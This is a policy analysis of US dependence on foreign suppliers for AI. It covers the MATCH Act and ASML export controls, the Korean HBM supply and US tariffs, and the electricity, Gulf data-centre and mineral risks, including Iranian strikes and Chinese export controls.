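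Supporters and opponents of the bill both expect China to try to replace ASML. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China and one of the bill's sponsors, thinks Beijing will use the machines to build up its own industry and then drive ASML out of the market. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales would only make Chinese rivals develop their own tools faster. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but years of American efforts to cut China off have already given it a strong reason to replace ASML.

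In the short term, the bill's ban on servicing would matter more than its ban on new sales. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+, so a sales ban would affect them slowly, while a servicing ban would affect machines they are already running. Critics say Chinese engineers would respond by taking the machines apart and learning to repair or copy them. The engineers might well manage the repairs, but copying the optics would be much harder.

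### How much ASML could lose

ASML earned €27 billion in China over three years, between 26% and 36% of its total revenue, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). The share was 33% in 2025, and the company expects it to be about 20% in 2026.

Estimates of the possible loss vary because they measure different things. Servicing in China brings in $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, and all Chinese sales could be worth up to $9 billion. IO+ also reports that Dassen warned a full ban on servicing could cut revenue by 14% to 15% and operating income by 16% to 17%. A 14% cut to ASML's 2025 revenue would be about €4.6 billion, at least three times what it earns from servicing in China. Dassen's figure makes sense only if it includes lost machine sales, perhaps because few Chinese companies would buy a machine that ASML could not maintain.

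Nicole Maes, a Dutch member of parliament, called the bill disastrous for ASML and therefore for the Dutch economy, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, Xinhua. That seems too strong, since ASML's quarterly profit has more than doubled in a year. The company could survive losing a fifth of its sales while demand from AI companies is so high. It would be in more trouble if that demand fell after it had permanently lost the Chinese market.

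China could also retaliate. IO+ reports that in 2026 Beijing adopted decrees with heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML might then have to break either American or Chinese law. Reiners adds that when China restricted rare earth exports in 2025 in response to American trade measures, European companies suffered too. He thinks Beijing would be glad to punish the Netherlands as a warning to others.

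### The Dutch response

The Dutch foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, lobbied against the bill in Washington in June 2026 and told reporters that export controls work best when countries cooperate out of conviction. In November, the Dutch foreign ministry told Politico that measures reaching into other countries were "unacceptable between partners". On 26 November, Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might lose all its business in China. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) describes a letter in which Dutch members of parliament warned American lawmakers that they could undermine the technological lead they want to protect.

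The Dutch government worked with Germany, France and the European Commission, and all three publicly supported it. At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on controls rather than impose them on each other, and that European controls had "no leakage". The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had claimed in June that one of ASML's most sophisticated machines had reached China, which ASML denied. Germany has its own reason to object, since the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf would lose orders if ASML did.

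The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" on 2 December while visiting the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Xinhua's *Le PM néerlandais critique le projet américain de nouvelles restrictions* (2026) reports that he plans to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami later that month. He has also announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

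Sjoerdsma says the cabinet is preparing for the bill to pass. If it does, the cabinet says it will ask Washington not to apply the restrictions. The EU could go further, because its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since late 2023, allows it to respond to economic pressure with tariffs or limits on access to its market. But many governments would have to agree, and most of them have no company like ASML to protect.

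### Where the bill stands

As of 5 December 2026, the MATCH Act is not law, but it has a good chance of passing within weeks. In July its supporters began trying to attach it and two other export control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Reiners writes that the MATCH Act looked unlikely to pass until a scandal over Nvidia chips smuggled to China weakened Jensen Huang, the former Nvidia chief executive, who had been Washington's most influential opponent of tighter controls.

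On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved the addition of the three bills. His was the last approval supporters needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congressional leaders expected to publish the text within days. According to Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026), a Dutch news agency report, a vote is expected in the middle of the month, and rejection is almost impossible as long as the MATCH Act is part of the defence bill. Opponents therefore have to get the Act removed or softened before the vote. If it passes unchanged and Trump signs the bill at the end of December, the 150 days will end in late May 2027.

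Another bill in the package, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop Nvidia from selling Blackwell-class accelerators to China for at least 18 months. Nvidia could still sell the older H200 there, case by case. The bill would partly address a European complaint that Washington asks ASML to give up Chinese customers while letting Nvidia keep some of its own.

### American technology or Dutch goodwill?

One explanation for Dutch cooperation so far is that ASML needs American technology, so the Dutch government eventually has to give in. Another is that the Dutch have cooperated as allies, and that each use of American pressure makes them less willing to cooperate again. The export controls of 2019 to 2024 offer some evidence for both.

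| Date | Control on exports to China | How it came about |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No EUV machines | Dutch government blocked the first sale after heavy American lobbying |
| September 2023 | Dutch licences for newer immersion DUV machines | Negotiations between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan |
| October 2023 | American licences for some older immersion machines | United States acted alone, using the zero threshold |
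| September 2024 | Dutch licences for the same older machines | Dutch government took over the licensing |
| December 2024 | Wider American rules on foreign-made chip equipment | United States exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls |

The events of October 2023 to September 2024 support the first explanation. Washington imposed a rule without Dutch consent, and within a year the Dutch government had adopted much the same rule. This gave it back control of the licences, but Washington had chosen which machines to restrict.

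The 2019 decision fits the second explanation better. Reuters reported in January 2020 that American officials had looked for a legal way to block the sale and found that less than 25% of the EUV machine's value was American, so they had to rely on persuasion, which worked. The EUV restriction is still the most valuable of these controls because it has kept every EUV machine out of China.

Washington's legal power has grown since 2019, but its demands have also become more expensive for the Dutch. The first control cost ASML a single sale, while the MATCH Act could cost it a fifth of its revenue and force it to break contracts. The Dutch predictably object more loudly now, so their anger alone doesn't prove that earlier pressure used up their goodwill. The Netherlands also joined Pax Silica in June 2026, the same month Sjoerdsma lobbied against the bill in Washington.

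If the MATCH Act passes, the Dutch government will probably complain and then comply in large part, because ASML depends on Cymer and on its American customers. The damage would come in areas where American law has limited reach. Dutch officials decide how hard to look for smuggled parts and how much to tell Washington about ASML's Chinese customers. ASML may try to use fewer American components in its next machines. Reiners warns that coercion would also help anti-American politicians in Europe just as European governments are becoming tougher on China. A leader might accept this damage if it expects to need ASML for only two or three more years, but that would be unwise if it expects to need ASML through the 2030s.

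### American start-ups

The United States could end its dependence on ASML if an American company built a replacement for ASML's machines. Two start-ups have attracted most of the attention, and both use particle accelerators to make light.

xLight, a Californian company whose executive chairman is the former Intel chief Pat Gelsinger, is developing a free-electron laser. It sends very fast electrons past a row of magnets, which make them give off EUV light, and one such source could supply several lithography machines. In December 2025 the Commerce Department agreed in principle to invest up to $150 million. At that point xLight had yet to build its full prototype, and it hoped to expose its first wafers by 2028. But xLight makes only a light source, designed to work with ASML's machines. If it succeeds, it will replace the part that already comes from San Diego, and American chipmakers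 will still need everything else from ASML.

Substrate, based in San Francisco, is trying to replace the whole machine. It uses X-rays, which have a shorter wavelength than EUV light, and plans to run its own chip factories instead of selling equipment. In October 2025 it published images of printed features about 12 nm wide, which would put it close to ASML's best machines in resolution. That is an impressive laboratory result, but a processor has dozens of layers that must line up to within a few nanometres, and a factory has to print them on more than a hundred wafers an hour for months. Substrate did not present a working processor or show that its machine could run at that pace. It said it would start production in 2028, three years after publishing the images, whereas ASML took about 13 years to go from its first prototypes to volume production.

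## Memory chips from South Korea

Even a processor made and packaged entirely in Arizona needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make about five sixths of the world's supply. The only other large maker, Micron, is American, so memory is the one major chip dependence for which the United States has a big domestic company as a supplier. But Micron makes its HBM in Asia, and the US government has spent much of 2026 pressing the Korean companies to build memory factories in America.

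### Why processors wait for memory

A language model writes its answer one small piece at a time. For each piece, the accelerator must read the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that the model learned in training. A B200 can read about 8 terabytes a second from its HBM. If it must read 160 gigabytes of parameters each time, it can do so at most 50 times a second (8,000 ÷ 160), however fast its processor dies can calculate. The accelerator can use each reading to write pieces of answers for many users at once, but every user's conversation also takes up memory.

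HBM is a stack of DRAM dies, the chips computers use for working memory. The maker etches thousands of tiny holes through each die, fills them with copper and grinds the die thinner than a human hair. It then stacks eight or twelve dies on a base die, and microscopic solder bumps connect the copper columns in each layer to those in the next. The columns give the stack a very wide connection to the processor. An ordinary memory module moves 64 bits at a time, a stack in the B200 moves 1,024, and an HBM4 stack, the newest generation, moves 2,048.

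Bonding the layers is difficult, and manufacturers use different methods. SK Hynix melts the solder in the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with a liquid resin, which also carries heat away. Samsung and Micron have mostly put a thin film between the dies and pressed them together with heat. One bad layer can ruin a stack. If each of twelve layers bonds correctly 99% of the time, 89% of stacks work (0.99^12), but only 69% work if the rate for each layer drops to 97%.

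The 192 gigabytes in a B200 come in eight stacks of eight dies, so its two processor dies need 64 functioning memory dies. Nvidia's newer Rubin accelerator has 288 gigabytes in eight stacks of twelve, or 96 dies. Manufacturers cannot add stacks after the package is sealed, so they store finished processor dies when HBM runs short. Nvidia could design a version with fewer stacks, but testing it would take time, and the accelerator would be slower and hold smaller models.

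### The shortage of 2026

HBM takes factory space from ordinary DRAM. Micron has estimated that a gigabyte of HBM3E, the generation used in the B200, needs about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. A company that moves a tenth of its wafers from ordinary memory to HBM loses 10% of its output in gigabytes and gets back about 3% as HBM. As a result, the AI boom has made memory scarce for other buyers too.

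DRAM contract prices rose 170% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, according to *Annual Consultation Report Korea 2025* (Koh, 2026), a study for AMRO, which monitors East Asian economies. South Korea exported $192 billion of chips in the first half of 2026, 162.5% more than a year earlier, according to *US seeks share of Korean chipmakers' 'excess profits'* (Lee, 2026). No memory maker can expand its factories that quickly, so most of the increase must come from higher prices. At the end of November, *Chipmakers set to sign agreements for Gwangju facilities amid US tariff pressure* (Nam, 2026) still described a global shortage, with big American technology companies asking South Korean chipmakers for more chips.

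### An American company with Asian factories

Micron develops its memory in Boise, Idaho, but it has made the dies for its HBM mainly in Japan and Taiwan and stacked them in Taiwan. A blockade of Taiwan would therefore cut off much of Micron's HBM along with TSMC's processors, though Micron is adding a packaging plant in Singapore. If a war in Korea stopped SK Hynix and Samsung instead, Micron could supply only about a sixth of the HBM the industry now uses.

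On 9 July 2026, Micron announced that it would invest about $250 billion in American manufacturing through 2035 (Lee, 2026, *Samsung, SK face new pressure to expand investment in US*). A year earlier the company had promised about $200 billion. At the start of 2026, it expected a new Idaho factory to produce its first wafers in mid-2027, a second Idaho factory to open at the end of 2028, and a factory in Clay, New York, to begin supplying customers around 2030. Micron also plans to stack HBM in the United States, but it needs the Idaho factories first, so large numbers of fully American stacks are unlikely before about 2029.

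Even then they would meet only a small part of the demand. Micron's 2025 plan was to make 40% of its DRAM in the United States. If the same were true of its HBM and it kept its present market share of about 17%, American factories would produce about 7% of the world's HBM. American companies have about 75% of the world's AI compute and would need roughly ten times as much. Micron could do better by winning customers from its South Korean competitors, but its share has recently fallen, from 21% at the end of 2025 to about 17%.

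### Pressure on Samsung and SK Hynix

At a ceremony at Micron's site in Clay that same day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called on Samsung and SK Hynix to build memory factories in the United States and said he was in talks with both. Neither company had plans to make DRAM in the country. Samsung's complex in Taylor, Texas, is a foundry, and SK Hynix's project in Indiana is a packaging plant.

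In September, Lutnick said that chip tariffs were moving forward and that companies without American production would pay heavily to enter the market. The Korea Daily's *US semiconductor tariffs* (2026) reports that Samsung has already committed more than $37 billion in the United States and SK Hynix $4 billion. Their plans at home are far larger. Inews24's *美, 호남 반도체 클러스터 지목* (2026) reports an 800 trillion won programme, worth more than $500 billion, for four factories in South Korea's south-west.

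President Trump went further on 4 December at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California. He said foreign companies that sold to Americans without building plants in America would face tariffs of 100%, 200% or 300%, depending on the industry. yam News' *川普再祭300％關稅威脅！不赴美設廠就課重稅 韓國半導體業首當其衝* (2026) reports that he named South Korea among the countries that had taken advantage of the United States and promised to lift the tariff once a company's American plant was producing. He did not announce a rate for memory.

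In November, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) found that policies in 14 economies had led to excess manufacturing capacity and burdened American commerce. In its notice on South Korea, USTR says that two companies, evidently Samsung and SK Hynix, hold more than 70% of the world DRAM market and 51% of sales of NAND flash, the memory that keeps data when the power is off. USTR proposed duties of up to 15% on Korean goods. Lee reports in *Korea challenges US claims of state-led overcapacity* (2026) that the rate could rise to 25% if talks fail or Seoul breaks its commitments.

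The duties would not apply to the chips that USTR complains about, because a separate tariff law, Section 232, already covers semiconductors, according to 안 (2026), in *[美 과잉생산 관세]반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져…부담은 비(非)232조 품목으로*. For other Korean goods, the immediate change would be small. The Korea Times' *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling* (2026) calculates that the tariff on goods already subject to a 12.5% rate would rise by at most 2.5 percentage points. South Korea obtained the 15% ceiling in 2025 by pledging $350 billion of investment in the United States. The proposal therefore puts pressure on the Korean government, while the threat to the memory makers comes from Trump and Lutnick.

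USTR's main example of excess capacity is the planned factory complex in the south-west. The trade representative, Jamieson Greer, says that such projects add supply without adding demand. Korean officials answer that companies are responding to the market, and it is odd to accuse a country of making too much memory when American companies are pressing it for more. Greer's argument is stronger as a forecast, because memory has a long history of slumps and the new factories might open during one. *USTR's Overcapacity Findings* (Gundermann, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, concludes that the proposed tariffs would make global overcapacity harder to solve.

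According to an industry source and a senior Korean official, American negotiators also told Seoul in June that the United States deserved a share of the memory makers' profits because American purchases had helped generate those profits. The Korean trade ministry said it knew nothing of this.

### Who would pay a tariff on scarce memory?

Suppose memory makers can produce only 100 HBM stacks this year. At $400 each, American companies buy 75 and everyone else buys 25. The United States then imposes a 100% tariff on the memory, including memory inside finished accelerators.

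The result depends on how American buyers react to the higher price. If every buyer halves its purchases whenever its price doubles, the price p that the makers receive has to satisfy

75 × 400/(2p) + 25 × 400/p = 100

which gives p = $250. The other possibility is that American companies insist on their 75 stacks whatever the price.

| | Makers receive per stack | American buyers pay | Stacks for American buyers |
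|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | $400 | $400 | 75 |
| Tariff, all buyers respond to price | $250 | $500 | 60 |
| Tariff, American buyers insist on 75 | $400 | $800 | 75 |

In the middle case, the Korean companies bear more than half of the tariff, but a fifth of the American supply goes abroad. In the last case, American companies keep their memory chips and pay the whole tariff.

The last case is closer to the present market. A B200 sells for several times what it costs to make, and Nvidia earns nearly $3,000 for each of the chip's eight memory stacks, so it would rather pay another $400 for a stack, or even another $1,200 under a 300% tariff, than lose the sale. A Korean industry source told inews24 that a further chip tariff was unlikely because it would also raise costs for big American technology companies.

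A U.S. tariff on memory alone would miss much of South Korea's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). South Korea sent only about 14% of its chip exports directly to the United States in the first half of 2026, and the HBM for most accelerators goes to Taiwan for packaging. Once packaging plants open in Arizona, they will have to import the HBM stacks themselves. Unless the tariff also covered finished accelerators, companies that package in America would then pay a tariff that companies packaging abroad avoid.

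Supporters of the tariff can reply that it is meant to get factories built, whoever pays in the meantime. The sums are large enough to matter, since a 25% tariff would collect about $19 billion a year if South Korea's direct chip exports to the United States stayed at June's $6.49 billion a month. But Trump's term ends in January 2029, probably before a factory started now could open, and the next president might drop the tariff after a company had paid for one.

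### The factory that SK Hynix did not build

On the day of Trump's speech, Reuters reported that SK Hynix's American subsidiary, Solidigm, had dropped a plan to build two factories in Marcy, New York. They would have made NAND flash for solid-state drives, which store data in computers and data centres. The planned investment was about $45 billion and might have grown to $100 billion, according to the Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026).

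Solidigm had made the project conditional on American licences to ship more chipmaking equipment to SK Hynix's factory in Dalian, China. The company wanted to expand the factory and use the revenue to help pay for the New York project. Washington delayed the licences and still had not granted them by 4 December. The plan put the US government's goal of getting SK Hynix to invest more in America in conflict with its goal of limiting chipmaking in China.

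Besides the problem with the licences, a market slowdown contributed to the decision, according to one of Reuters' sources. NAND prices fell in November, and the research firm TrendForce expects supply to exceed demand in 2027. China Money Network's *SK Hynix Drops $45 Billion New York Chip Factory Plans* (2026) adds that the local county executive mentioned a federal tax credit that expires at the end of the year. This is presumably the 35% credit for chip factories, which could have been worth up to $16 billion to the project. Solidigm might have hesitated even with the licences, but the delay left it little time to start building before the credit expired.

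The administration had reason to be cautious, because more American equipment in Dalian would have increased memory production in China, where engineers can take their skills to local competitors. Losing a NAND factory also does little harm to the American lead in AI, because HBM and processors limit the number of accelerators much more than storage does.

SK Hynix's Indiana plant matters more for AI, although it costs less than a tenth as much. The company broke ground in West Lafayette on 27 August (Wang, 2026, *US chip tariffs raise stakes for Samsung, SK Hynix's US memory plans*). The $4 billion site will package HBM and test new designs, with mass production planned for the second half of 2029 (Lee, 2026, *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*). Since SK Hynix plans no DRAM factory in the United States, the DRAM dies will presumably come from Korea. The plant could finish HBM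 stacks for American accelerators, but it would stop soon after a war or blockade cut off the dies.

### What could South Korea withhold?

A Korean ban on HBM exports would stop most of the world's accelerator production once stocks ran out, but such a ban is very hard to imagine. The United States keeps about 28,500 troops in South Korea and promises to defend it against nuclear-armed North Korea. Korean memory makers depend on American machines and need Washington's permission to import more of them into their plants in China. Koh estimates that these plants account for 30% to 40% of Samsung's and SK Hynix's output.

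The American threat has limits too. If Washington cut off equipment to the Korean companies, American AI developers would soon run short of memory. Washington can more safely refuse licences for the Korean companies' plants in China, but Solidigm's decision shows that the United States can lose investment as a result.

Seoul and its companies have milder options. The companies can build their newest factories in Korea, as they already plan to, and put off American projects for commercial reasons that are hard to dispute. They can also sign long-term contracts with whichever customers offer the best terms, American or not. The government can resist tighter controls on sales to China, which, together with Hong Kong, has taken about 60% of Korean chip exports over the past decade.

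For a government that expects transformative AI before 2029, the most valuable thing South Korea could offer is a larger share of the high-bandwidth memory its existing factories make. The US government has mostly asked for new factories in the United States, which would open too late.

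## Energy, data centre sites and minerals from abroad

AI accelerators need buildings and a steady supply of electricity, and American companies are looking for both in the Persian Gulf as well as at home. Some supporters of the Gulf projects argue that the United States can't keep its AI lead with domestic power alone. This claim is doubtful for fuel, which the country has in abundance, but stronger for the equipment that turns fuel into electricity. Refined minerals pose a different problem because China is the main supplier.

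### Enough electricity at home?

CNAS sees chips as the tightest limit on AI growth, but Rhodium Group considers energy supply and transmission the main constraint on new data centres everywhere outside China.

A 2024 projection that Akimitsu cites puts data centres' share of American electricity use at 6.7% to 12% in 2028, up from 4.4% in 2023. If total demand is about 4,480 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, the official forecast for 2027, that share would be 300 to 540 TWh, compared with roughly 180 TWh in 2023. The extra 120 to 360 TWh looks manageable given that American power plants raised their annual output by 423 TWh between 2020 and 2025, although 2020 was a pandemic year with low demand, and homes, cars and factories will take part of any growth.

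Chip production implies a larger need for power. The big AI chip companies used about 36,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025. A wafer holds about 64 dies of the B200's size, and if 60% of them work, it yields 19 accelerators with two dies each. At that rate, the companies produce about 8 million accelerators a year. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) estimates that 500,000 comparable chips need a gigawatt (GW), so a year's production needs about 16 GW. If American companies take 75% of the chips, they need 12 GW of new power every year, or about 105 TWh if the chips run all the time. Total American generation has been growing by about 85 TWh a year.

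Retired chips free up some power, so the actual need is smaller. The limits on chips and power are still close enough that either could be reached first in a given year or region, which may be why CNAS and Rhodium disagree.

Akimitsu reports that proposed power plants in the United States with about 2,600 GW of capacity are waiting for a grid connection. The typical wait is five years, up from less than two in 2008, and a new transmission line can take four to eight years to build. Developers will abandon many of the proposed plants, but building a tenth of the capacity would still add 260 GW.

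Companies can avoid some of the delay by generating their own power. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, runs on a mix of on-site natural gas and grid power, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand*. On-site power often costs more, but Akimitsu notes that electricity is a small share of the full cost of an AI data centre, most of which goes on hardware. A company in a hurry can afford the extra expense. The leader may therefore save time by using foreign power, but it doesn't strictly need to.

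### Domestic fuel, imported equipment

Natural gas is the largest source of American electricity, and the United States produces more of it than any other country, so no foreign government can cut off that supply. Nuclear fuel, however, depends heavily on foreign suppliers. American plants provided only about 28% of the uranium enrichment that the country's reactor owners bought in 2023, and Russia provided 27%. Congress banned Russian imports in 2024 but allowed waivers until the end of 2027. The main commercial enrichment plant in the United States belongs to Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company.

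Generating equipment is harder to get than fuel. Most large gas turbines come from GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan. All three have American factories, so the wait for delivery matters more than the supplier's nationality. A company that ordered a large turbine in 2025 often had to wait until about 2030.

The United States depends more on imports for transformers, which raise the voltage of electricity for long-distance lines and lower it again for buildings. The research firm Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that foreign factories met about 80% of American demand for large power transformers, and that buyers waited about two and a half years. Many of these factories are in friendly countries such as Mexico and South Korea.

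Batteries are the part of the power supply most dependent on a rival. Data centres use them to smooth sudden swings in demand and to store solar power. China makes nearly all of the world's lithium iron phosphate cells, the usual type for grid storage. According to Akimitsu, China also does 93% of the processing of graphite, which battery electrodes require.

Losing these imports would slow the construction of new data centres, much as losing new machines from ASML would slow the growth of chip production. It would not shut down those already running, because transformers last for decades and reactors normally go 18 to 24 months between refuellings. An American company that has to wait two years for a transformer has good reason to consider building in a country where one is available.

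### The offer from the Gulf

In May 2025, President Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) unveiled a planned 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest such project outside the United States. The Emirati company G42 leads the project. The first part of the campus, a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE, is for OpenAI.

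Speed is the strongest argument for building in the UAE. The state controls the land and the utilities, and can approve a site and its power lines together. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* puts the start of land clearing in June 2025 and projects a full gigawatt by January 2028. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's 2 GW site in Shackelford County, Texas, to be complete in late 2028. The Texas site is twice as large, so the dates are weak evidence of how fast each country builds.

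Gulf governments also have money to spend on infrastructure before customers arrive. In November 2026 Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund signed two loans for Humain, the kingdom's state-backed AI company. *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), a post on Nexithon Technologies' company blog, reports that one loan provides up to $293 million for about 25 megawatts of chips, and the other up to $373 million for grid connections that could serve 1 gigawatt. The chips therefore cost about $12 million per megawatt and the grid connections about $0.4 million. Building grid connections early costs little compared with leaving chips idle, and American utilities could in principle do the same.

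The Middle East Institute adds that the United States needs sites abroad because it competes with China on how much compute it can deploy in total. American cloud companies could serve Asia and Africa from the Gulf, which would give countries in those regions less reason to choose Chinese technology. This argument appeals most to people who measure an AI lead by the number of foreign users. For someone who only wants to train the best model first, a site that serves customers in Africa helps mainly by earning money.

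The Gulf's spare power is also limited. At full capacity, the Abu Dhabi campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

### Stolen models and a powerful landlord

Opponents worry most about theft. A data centre needs a copy of a model's parameters, or weights, to run it, and a thief who gets them can run the model without paying to develop it. The 160 gigabytes in the earlier memory example would fit on a small portable drive. Keeping training in America solves only part of the problem, because a Gulf site also needs the weights to answer users' questions. Companies can encrypt the weights and restrict who enters the building, but they have to trust local staff, contractors and security services more than they would at home.

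The host might also use the site as leverage. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE and that OpenAI only uses them. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. In a dispute, OpenAI would be his tenant. That would put the American side in a weaker position than the arrangement CNAS described, in which American companies run most of the exported chips themselves.

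How much that matters depends on what other sites OpenAI can use. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of older Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. It projects 2.0 million H100-equivalents at Stargate UAE in early 2028. By late 2028, it projects 4.2 million at Shackelford County and 5.1 million at the New Mexico site (*OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*). The UAE site would have 18% of the compute at these three sites. Losing the UAE site would hurt OpenAI, but the UAE would be left with chips that need American software, spare parts and eventually replacements.

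### Licences and buildings

American export licences give Washington leverage of its own. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Middle East Institute urged the department to publish those requirements so that companies would know what protection against theft and leaks to build in.

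At the institute's ratio of chips to power, 35,000 chips would use about 70 MW, or 1.4% of the planned Abu Dhabi campus. Epoch AI cites reports of a larger allowance of 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year for G42, Oracle or both. Each year's chips would use about 200 MW, enough for the first stage of Stargate UAE. Reaching a gigawatt by January 2028 would take a bigger allowance, even if newer chips each use more power. Washington can therefore slow the project every year by not raising the allowance.

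As of 18 November 2026, Epoch AI listed Stargate UAE as under construction, with no computing capacity in operation and 200 MW projected for December. The projection relies on satellite images from November 2025, taken before the war with Iran, so a delay is plausible.

Saudi Arabia has some equipment running. Telecompaper's *AMD, Cisco and Humain say Saudi AI infrastructure goes live* reports that a system of AMD accelerators is serving Humain's customers in the kingdom and abroad. Most of the rest is not yet running. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that work has started on the first 100 MW of a 1.5 GW campus on the Red Sea. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that in October Humain added 84 MW of Nvidia computing to its plans, including 50 MW for an unnamed American customer. Humain's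 nationwide target is more than 6 GW.

### War reaches the data centres

The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March, Iran's attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later, according to the Reuters report *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026).

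In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war. American forces can help defend the data centre, but their presence also makes the area a target.

The UAE has since been revising its plans, six people told Reuters. Four of them said the single campus of about 26 square kilometres would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering air defences, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. The first gigawatt of capacity is expected to go ahead at the current site, with extra protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

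Spreading data centres out makes a single strike less damaging, but it removes some of the Gulf's appeal. Each new site needs its own power lines and guards, and blast-resistant concrete and backup cooling add to the cost. A company can easily answer users' questions from scattered sites, but training one large model across them is harder because the chips must exchange huge amounts of data. The Gulf's sites may therefore become more useful for selling AI services than for developing new models.

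The UAE and Saudi Arabia have both kept building data centres, so the war has not disproved the case for the Gulf. But it has made American sites more attractive by comparison, because they don't need missile interceptors. A year's wait for power in Texas matters less if the alternative is half a year of disruption in Abu Dhabi.

### Gas and helium for Asian chip factories

The war also endangered supplies to the factories that make American companies' chips. Qatar is one of the world's largest exporters of liquefied natural gas and provides about a third of the world's helium, separated from the same gas. Its shipments to Asia pass through the Strait of Hormuz, a narrow passage along Iran's coast.

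Taiwan closed its last nuclear reactor in May 2025 and gets nearly half of its electricity from gas, almost all of it imported. About a third of those imports have come from Qatar. Taiwan keeps roughly 11 days of gas in storage, which would last about 33 days if it lost Qatar's share and kept using gas at the same rate. In that time the government could buy cargoes from elsewhere at a higher price and tell industries other than chipmaking to use less. TSMC, which uses close to a tenth of the island's electricity, would probably be among the last to lose power. A blockade would be much worse because it would stop all gas imports at once.

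South Korea depends less on gas for electricity and also has nuclear plants, but its memory makers need helium. They blow it against the backs of wafers to cool them during etching and use it to find leaks in vacuum equipment, and few other gases could replace it. Helium is hard to store because the liquid slowly boils away, and even an insulated container holds it for only about six weeks. As with gallium, the danger is a shortage rather than a higher price.

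The United States has plenty of gas and is a large helium producer, but it is still exposed to shortages abroad. If a Taiwanese factory loses power or a Korean one runs out of helium, American companies get fewer accelerators. American exporters can replace some of the missing supplies, which gives Washington another way to support its partners, but a tanker from the American Gulf Coast takes weeks to reach Taiwan. Even if a leading AI power expects to win a war in the Middle East, it therefore has to consider how the war could disrupt the energy supply of the Asian factories it relies on.

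### Minerals from a rival

Taiwan and South Korea want American factories and data centres to get the supplies they need, but China has already withheld materials from the United States. It required export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023 and banned their export to the United States in December 2024. The price of gallium outside China rose sharply afterwards.

Beijing widened its controls in 2025, then suspended some of them after Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea that autumn. In November 2026 it extended the suspensions, but for two months each instead of another year:

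| Chinese control | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States (2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses, for American military users (2024) | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium (April 2025) | In force |
| Wider controls on five more rare earths, processing equipment and foreign products containing Chinese rare earths (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

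The dates come from Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) and, for rare earths, AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the military ban remains, and a newsletter, Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), reports that the April 2025 licences do too.

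Zhou Mi, a Chinese trade researcher quoted in Global Times, sees China's extension of the rare earth suspension as goodwill, while Global Rift describes it as a reminder of who controls the supply. The two readings are compatible, since China granted the extension while negotiating a lasting trade deal with Washington, and two-month extensions let it reconsider its concessions more often.

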